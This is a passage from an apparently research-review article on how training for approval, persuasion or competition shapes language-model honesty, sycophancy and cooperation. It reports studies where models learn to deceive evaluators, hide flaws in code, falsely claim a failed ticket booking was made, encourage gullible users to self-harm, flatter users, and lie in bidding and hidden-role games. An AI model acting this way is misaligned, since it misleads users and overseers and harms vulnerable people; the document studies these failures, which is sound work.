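The table gives results for text feedback. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to misrepresent the product (sales) or contain disinformation (elections and social media).

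| Task and model | Win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but the absolute rates are less dramatic. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches grew by 40%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. This increase brought almost no extra sales, so it fits poorly with the idea that a model trades honesty for success.

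Llama's social media posts are the clear exception, because disinformation fell while the win rate rose. The simulated readers saw the posts but not the articles, so they could not have rewarded accuracy directly. They probably rewarded some other quality that was correlated with it. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by life story, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. The side effects of seeking an audience's approval therefore depend on what that audience likes.

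El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. That is 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the gain in appeal carried over to real readers. Real readers may not reward false statements to the same extent, though, since some could recognise the falsehoods from their own knowledge.

The training is both competitive and based on approval. As in Self-Play Preference Optimization, one message can win only if the other loses, but the winner is the message the audience approves of more. The training signal is second-hand human feedback, and the model is updated as it would be in imitation learning. The main difference from ordinary feedback is that the audience chooses the message it would act on rather than the one it thinks is better. The study has no comparison in which the same audience scores messages one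 at a time, so it can't show that competition, rather than training for approval, caused the increase in falsehoods.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies competition between models that bid for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, a client describes a job, and two bidders with private information about their costs and abilities make offers. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor who knows the bidders' private information and counts their deceptive claims.

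The bidders "evolve" by reviewing a session and then rewriting their own text instructions, which they do only once in the main experiments. Their parameters don't change, so the study is about adaptation during use, and its results show how models apply what they learned in earlier training.

The six models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When their instructions didn't mention deception, they won 2–10% of contracts before the rewrite and 20–48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 84–94% to 90–98%. The share of turns that contained deception rose more, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

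Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception emerge, but the models were already deceiving the client in most sessions, so competition seems to have increased deception rather than created it. The rewrite could also draw on the rival's offer, which might help a bidder win without more lies. In their written reflections, the models often chose deception deliberately, Gemini in 80% of cases and Qwen in 60%.

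In another condition, the researchers told the models to favour honest strategies when rewriting their instructions. Gemini then won every contract, but this is weak evidence about how honest bidders would fare, because these bidders were probably not very honest. By the auditor's count, Gemini and Kimi K2 made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four without such guidance. The researchers interpret the increase as extra rhetorical effort, although they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims.

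### Werewolf and other hidden-role games

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves eliminate a villager each night, and by day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. Werewolves have to lie to win, and villagers have to detect lies and convince each other.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, first trained a model to imitate human Werewolf players. They used 331 games from 17 experienced players, who also wrote down the reasons for their decisions, and strategy guides with advice on how a werewolf can impersonate the seer, a villager who can check other players' identities. The model learned to deceive as people do, without any reward for it. When human players had to say whether each of the others was a person or an AI, they identified GPT-4o correctly 76.6% of the time and the imitation-trained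 model 53.0% of the time.

The researchers then had the model play with a varied group of other models and sorted its moves into good and bad. The criteria included rules of thumb for good play, fact checks by GPT-4o, and the other players' votes, on the theory that a player who is voted out has probably spoken badly. This raised the model's average win rate against other models from 54.6% to 61.0%. Against experienced people, the final model won 12 of 20 games, including 7 of 10 as the werewolves. With so few games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

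In a test with smaller models, the average win rate was 53.4% after training against this varied group and 48.3% after self-play. Judging each move also worked better than sorting moves by whether the team won, because players on winning teams make mistakes too.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, used wins and losses as the training signal, apart from a penalty for unreadable moves. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first imitated the winners' turns from games between stronger models. It then learned by reinforcement on Werewolf and two similar games, playing one seat beside frozen copies of itself against Google's Gemma 3. Its win rate against Gemma on these games rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement. On three games it had not practised, its win rate was 39% before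 training, 40% after imitation and 54% after reinforcement. The 54% is unreliable, since a second run of the same training ended at 38%.

The results differ between the side that hides and the side that searches. The table covers all six games and includes a second opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, that the model did not play against in training.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement |
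|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Searching, against the new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding, against the new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement made the model better at finding hidden players, whoever the opponent was. It learned to share what it knew, check claims against public evidence and coordinate its votes. The same training made it much better at deceiving Gemma but no better at deceiving the new opponent, so all the improvement in hiding that carried over to the new opponent came from imitation. This is probably because a successful lie depends on what a particular listener will believe, while evidence against a liar looks much the same in any game.

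A reward for influence can also encourage lies where the game doesn't require them. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify a hidden impostor, and rewards messages for their effect on other players' beliefs. The trained crewmates sometimes lied, although they had no secret to protect. People do this too, so the lying may have come from human text, the reward, or both. Without extra safeguards, the reward failed more completely in *One Model, All Roles* (2026). Self-play at Werewolf started from human experts' games, but the models soon exploited the reward and learned little of use.

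Ye and colleagues compare lying in Werewolf to bluffing in poker and consider it fundamentally different from deception in real life. Qwen's hiding skill did not carry over to a new opponent, which gives some support to the hope that such skill does not extend beyond the game. But after their training, the Old Bailey prosecutors also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had never practised. Adding evidence that the listener can't check might work on almost anyone, while a lie that fools Gemma may not work on other opponents.

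## Misleading and flattering the people who give feedback

The Old Bailey prosecutors and the Werewolf players had the task of persuading someone. Most models trained on human feedback have other tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, and their reward models don't predict how far a listener's beliefs will move. They may still become persuasive, because training rewards them whenever a judge approves of a reply, so it also rewards anything that makes a bad reply look good. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model wins approval by telling people what they want to hear.

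### How approval and quality come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct program. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that verdict, such as a reward model's score, and it reproduces the person's mistakes. A trick that raises only the training reward is easy to catch because anyone who reads the output will see that it is bad, so tricks that also fool people are more dangerous.

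Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a hard question correctly. It can confidently give its best guess or answer "I don't know".

| Reply | Chance that the rater approves | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90% | +1 |
| Convincing wrong answer | 60% | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 40% | 0 |

The rater approves the confident guess 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69% of the time, although its average true value is −0.4. Training will therefore favour guessing over the honest reply. It would favour the honest reply only if the rater approved fewer than 19% of the wrong answers.

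The same arithmetic shows what training does to the answers themselves. If c is the share of answers that are right, t the rater's approval of right answers and q the approval of wrong ones, total approval is

A = c·t + (1 − c)·q

Raising accuracy by 10 percentage points would raise approval by 3 points, because the rater approves right answers only 30 points more often than wrong ones. Making wrong answers convincing enough to be approved 10 points more often would raise it by 7. With a stricter rater, who approves only 10% of wrong answers, the same gain in accuracy would add 8 points. The incentive to be right weakens as raters get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. None of this requires the model to intend deception.

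### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. A person, who could consult the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, and a student with programming experience had ten minutes to examine and test it. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

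For the reading questions, the researchers trained models with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The researchers had too little human data on the programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

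| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so they were not getting careless. Its faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. On the reading questions, the evidence that the trained model invented was more believable than before.

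As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the true reward, given for a right answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

However, the reading experiments had a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens before the model saw it. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward models never saw the passage. In the formula, the model could hardly raise c, so it could gain only by raising q. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about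 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer model and written reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but kept the passages shortened, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement.

Wen and colleagues replied that human evaluators have limited information in practice. That is a fair reason to use a poorly informed judge, but few developers would hide most of a text from the model that has to answer questions about it. The reading results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. Still, Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would approve more of the 28% of answers that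 were still wrong. The programming result is less affected, though the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs.

### Simulated users and the gullible few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users instead of hired evaluators. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. There were four settings:

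- **Therapy.** The user wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage it.
- **Booking.** The user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** The user was unsure about trying something harmful, and a user who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks.
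- **Politics.** The user's question revealed an opinion, and the model learned to agree with it, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found similar ones in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, they also trained models with a mix of gullible and non-gullible users. Even when only 2% were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them to harm themselves, while giving everyone else sound advice.

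Such targeting is hard to see in average ratings. If 2% of users are gullible and approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of sound advice 80% of the time, then giving everybody sound advice gets 79.0% approval. Encouraging only the gullible users gets 80.2%. A developer would hardly notice the difference, but approval among gullible users triples, which gives training a strong signal. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

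Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This improved the scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about tickets to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

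The main limitation of the study is that its users were simulated by a language model instructed to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show what training does with such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues concede that their advice setting is unrealistic, since harmful choices there turned out well for the user. Each conversation also lasted only one or two exchanges, so users never returned to report problems such as a missing ticket. The two groups of users may have been easier to tell apart than they would be in real life, though the targeting persisted when the descriptions didn't explicitly call a user gullible.

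### Ratings from real users

Meta has since trained a model on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a reward model predicted whether users of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which they did for about one message in 1,000. The researchers added this prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting models on users.

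| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a clear example of a model exploiting its reward. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who had typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

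These results confirm with real people that training on users' reactions can reward the wrong behavior, though the resulting habit was more silly than harmful. The helpfulness and safety rewards may have prevented worse behavior. The main results are also averages over at least a million prompts per model, so they would not reveal harm to a small group.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for more serious cases, those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, and in others it supplied word-for-word scripts for messages to a romantic partner. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe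 potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average.

This is a correlation, and people who want a script may just be pleased to get one. Still, it suggests that real users give the kind of ratings Williams and colleagues simulated. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. That is a smaller share than the 2% of users who were gullible in the simulation, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting faded as the share fell. Waiting for users to change their minds would only partly correct the ratings, because although some who had sent messages written by Claude soon regretted it, most who had adopted false beliefs kept them.

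### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and four days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

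A small change in the weights can have a large effect, because training favours whichever reply has the higher total. Say the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and the users' signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the users' signal makes up 30% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

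OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead because of their response. The user trial wasn't an independent check, because it measured thumbs-up ratings among other things and so relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win.

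This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good.

### Sycophancy in newer models

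Users are often right, so counting how often a model agrees with them isn't enough to measure sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. An AI judge scored the replies, and its verdicts matched human verdicts on about 92% of the examples people checked.

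Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0% of messages from those who seemed open to it.

When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, the average rate rose by 7 percentage points. It rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Personal details mattered more here than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where they barely helped a model to persuade people. The exact figures will date quickly, because several of these models already have successors, but the wide range shows that some developers had almost eliminated this kind of agreement, at least on these messages.

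Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measure sycophancy without deciding which answer is right. They word the same content to lean towards one answer and then towards the opposite one, and measure how far the model's agreement shifts. In the six models they tested, agreement shifted further when the wording expressed more certainty.

Users who are not in crisis are affected too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with someone else. Sycophancy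 therefore also harms the other person in the conflict, who does not rate the model's response.

### Raters and users as judges

Paid raters follow guidelines and judge either other people's conversations or ones they hold in order to rate them. Users judge replies to their own questions, so they know better than a rater whether the advice suited their situation, but they also have more reason to enjoy hearing that they were right.

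Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets in which people chose between replies. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published, paid workers wrote requests and picked the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries to record diverse values. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

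| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Over all claims, the paid workers in HH-RLHF favoured agreement slightly more than the users of Chatbot Arena did. But when someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, where agreement does harm, Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred the reply that agreed, while the annotators of Community Alignment leaned towards the one that didn't. The three datasets contain different questions and replies from different models, so the type of judge may not explain all of these differences.

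Raters are also harder to target individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will score its reply. Williams and colleagues point out that raters who chat with the model themselves lose some of this protection.

Meta chose trained annotators as the main judges for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering, so Meta used two of these signals, whether people continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, mainly to select training examples. Trained annotators did not remove the problem. When Meta released the twelfth version, a reward model scored its replies higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but people used it less than the previous version, and it had begun to overuse emojis.

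### Evidence that feedback teaches honesty

Human feedback can reward accuracy as well as flattery. A rater who catches an error gives the reply a low score, and a user whose code crashes can press thumbs-down. The corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues is good evidence for this. Its reward model had learned from ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena, and training on its scores raised accuracy by 23 points once both the reward model and the model being trained could see the text. When the trained model could find the right answer, giving that answer was apparently the easiest way to score well.

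The preference data support the same view. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement most when the user had a good point, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation of sycophancy. Feedback can also teach restraint. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so Han and colleagues countered this with a reward model trained on expert annotators' safety judgements. OpenAI's remark about its main reward signal also suggests that feedback can have this effect, although the company doesn't say how much of that signal comes from people.

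But training can amplify even a weak preference for agreement. In the Chatbot Arena data, excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time, which is a lead of 0.36 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reward model learned to add that bonus to every agreeable reply, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of such replies by exp(3.6), or about 37, raising a reply's probability from 10% to 80%. A good reward model would favour agreement only in contexts where it is welcome, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these data to test this. Sharma and colleagues tested an existing reward model that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply more likely to distort the user's judgement, and did not reliably penalise such replies.

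### Remedies for gameable feedback

Giving the judge better information addresses the cause most directly, because the judge is then less likely to approve wrong answers and more likely to reward accurate ones. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues and the correction by Chandna and colleagues both support this approach. It works less well for personal advice, where the judge may have no reference answer and the harm may appear weeks later.

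Replacing human raters with AI judges moves the problem into the judges' instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for desirable values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model under 20 such sets of criteria, and under 20 others that favoured the opposite of each value. The models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases under the first group, 36.9% under the second and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to cause problems, but the effect was still growing when training stopped. Developers can at least read a judge's written criteria and remove lines that encourage sycophancy before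 training, which they can't do with a rater's habits.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, Han and colleagues got about a third of the gain in hearts with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and saw none of the repeated goodbyes. After the twelfth version failed, Nie and colleagues treated a win rate above 65% according to their own reward model as a warning sign, and the next three versions did better with users. Both limits came from trial and error on one product, so other developers would have to find their own. Both also depend on developers noticing the damage in averages, which is difficult if the model misbehaves with only a few people.

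Some remedies work after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile when a question calls for correction. The profile's effect fell from 7 points to 3.9 when a long technical conversation separated it from the message. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model not to be sycophantic brought moderate improvements and sometimes backfired. When they instead asked the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell close to zero in all six models, and the models still changed their answers in response to real evidence.

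## Cooperation and bargaining without self-play

If a model has never trained against other players, its behaviour in a game or negotiation depends on habits it learned from text, demonstrations and feedback. If it has learned to agree too readily with users, it may also concede too readily to an opponent.

### Agreeableness and reciprocity

A player cooperates by choosing actions that raise the joint payoff. An agreeable player cooperates regardless of what its partner does, while a reciprocal player keeps cooperating only with partners who cooperate too. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table shows what a player earns against three kinds of partner in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

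| Partner | Earnings from always cooperating | Earnings from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable (always cooperates) | 20 | 30 |
| Reciprocal (tit-for-tat) | 20 | 12 |
| Selfish (always defects) | 0 | 10 |

A player gains 10 points by defecting against an agreeable partner, and so has a reason to exploit one, but loses 8 points by defecting against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. Two agreeable players would always cooperate, as would two reciprocal ones, so researchers can tell the two types apart only by pairing them with a partner that defects.

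In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired models with scripted partners in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection. An extortionate partner exploited the model often and cooperated just enough to give it some reason to cooperate. On average, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with the generous partner and 18% with the extortionate one. This clear reciprocity makes the models hard to exploit.

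The models differed in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation. Defecting in the last round earns more. In the game in the table, a player who cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 21.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tests for generosity that doesn't depend on getting anything back. Each model had to earn credits to pay for its computing, and chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, and would let itself be shut down to keep the partner running. It behaved much the same when the prompt said future partners would see its choices.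 GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more in that case, so they probably gave partly to earn goodwill.

Fable was therefore closer to agreeable in this test, although its partners never had a chance to exploit it. Perrault and Wilder warn that framing the task differently can dramatically change how these models behave. Companies don't publish their full training recipes, so neither study can trace a behaviour to a particular stage of training.

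### Seven model lineages at three stages

Some developers of open models release a copy from each stage of training. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared such copies from seven lineages, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. For each lineage, it compared the base model, the model after demonstration fine-tuning, and the model after further preference or reward training. In four lineages, this last stage was direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. In two it was reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in one it was reinforcement learning on mathematics.

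The models played seven social dilemmas. In the public-goods game, for example, each of three players keeps one point or puts it into a pool, and every point in the pool might give each player 0.6 points. If everyone contributes, each player gets 1.8, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A player who keeps their point while the other two contribute gets 2.2. The other games included a shared resource that players could overuse, a task that needed only one volunteer, and a project that failed unless enough players joined.

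Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so this was a test rather than self-play training. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and instructions to aim for long-run points. The models could see the last two rounds in some runs and the last forty in others. The first two rows below are averages over the six games with two choices per player. The other rows show cooperation rates with forty visible rounds.

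| | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation from seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 | −1.2 points | −8.1 points | −10.9 points |
| Lineages in which cooperation fell | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Public goods, cheapest contribution | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Public goods, most expensive contribution | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
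| Donating to others, highest benefit | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Joining a group project, highest reward | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

An earlier paper, *The Memory Curse* (2026), named the fall in cooperation and found that explicit reasoning made it worse. Post-training enlarged the fall by 9.8 points on average, and 6.9 of those points had already appeared after training on demonstrations. The remaining 2.8 could be due to chance, given how much the lineages differ. InternLM2 was the only lineage in which post-training reduced the fall. Its base model lost 7.6 points with the longer history, and its later versions lost less than 3.

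A longer history could hurt cooperation by keeping old defections in view. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, and they then keep taking turns to defect. Each alternates between earning 3 and 0, averaging 1.5 per round instead of the 2 they would earn by cooperating. Players who see only the last two rounds soon lose sight of a defection, but players who see forty may keep retaliating long afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar feedback loop, in which players withdraw after a defection and don't readily resume cooperating.

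Selfishness alone is a poor explanation for the failure to cooperate. With a 99% chance of another round, a game would last 100 rounds on average. In the public-goods example, a player who holds back gains 0.4 points once, but if cooperation collapses, everyone loses 0.8 points in every later round, so a patient selfish player would try to prevent the collapse.

Liu and colleagues also gave models the same records of past public-goods games, so that differences in the models' own play couldn't affect the result. Showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after training on demonstrations and by 22 points after the last training stage. When the prompt said that this was the final round, the drops were 16 and 12 points. There is no future cooperation to protect in a final round, so the models were apparently reacting to how others had behaved. However, results varied widely between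 lineages, and hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may have affected contributions.

### What imitation preserves

In CoopShift, most of the change in cooperation came with demonstrations, which are a form of imitation. This fits badly with the simple and popular account that a model inherits people's willingness to cooperate by imitating them, then gradually loses it through reinforcement learning.

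The base models' high cooperation rates are also doubtful evidence of human cooperation. In the public-goods game, the base versions of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 contributed at least 98% of the time, whether contributing was cheap or expensive. Mistral's base model contributed about 48% of the time at every price. The average of nearly 60% therefore combines models that almost always contributed with others that contributed about half the time or less, and most models' rates changed little with the price.

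In the seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount. They do best jointly if both claim a lot, but the lower claimant gets a bonus. SmolLM2's base model, which was generous in the other games, chose claims close to the minimum. A fixed preference for one position in a list of options could explain both behaviors. A model with such a preference has little cooperation to lose when it sees a longer history. After training on demonstrations, claims in this game rose on average, so on this measure post-training made the models more cooperative.

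People don't contribute at a constant rate either. Liu and colleagues point to experiments in which contributions decline because people match others' giving imperfectly. If everyone gives 90% of the previous round's average, an average contribution of 20 falls to about 7 within ten rounds. A faithful imitator of people should therefore show some decline. A model can predict other people's moves well and still play oddly itself, so this is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' finding that base models predict people better in long games.

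Demonstrations probably change behaviour by showing the model an assistant that reads a question, follows its instructions and works towards an answer. A model trained on them should attend more to the rules, the payoffs and the instruction to earn points. The cooperation rates support this. When contributing to the public good became more expensive, cooperation fell by about 3 percentage points in base models and 10 in models trained on demonstrations. The training made models more sensitive to the cost of cooperating, but it did not make them good at sustaining cooperation.

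Preference and reward training had a less consistent effect. In single public-goods decisions, models cooperated 8.6 points more after this stage than before it, but in repeated play the difference disappeared. In the volunteering game, the difference went from +2.7 points in single decisions to −7.3 in repeated play, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven lineages. Judges usually score one reply at a time, so training may favour gestures that look good in isolation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

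They did follow one lineage, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. With forty visible rounds, its average cooperation in five games was 46% for the base model, 45% after demonstrations and 39% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The next stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints in prompts, and cooperation rose to 53%. It was still 52% at the end, after training on mathematics and programming. None of these later stages rewarded cooperation, so training for an unrelated purpose can evidently raise it as well as lower it.

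### Reasoning models and public goods

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason before answering were less cooperative than ordinary chat models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, giving each agent 20 tokens per round. Each contributed token became 1.6 tokens, shared equally, so in a full group the contributor got back only 0.23.

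Before each round, agents could join a group that allowed sanctions. Members of that group could spend one token to reward another member with one token or fine them three. Free riders in the table are those who contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
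| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |

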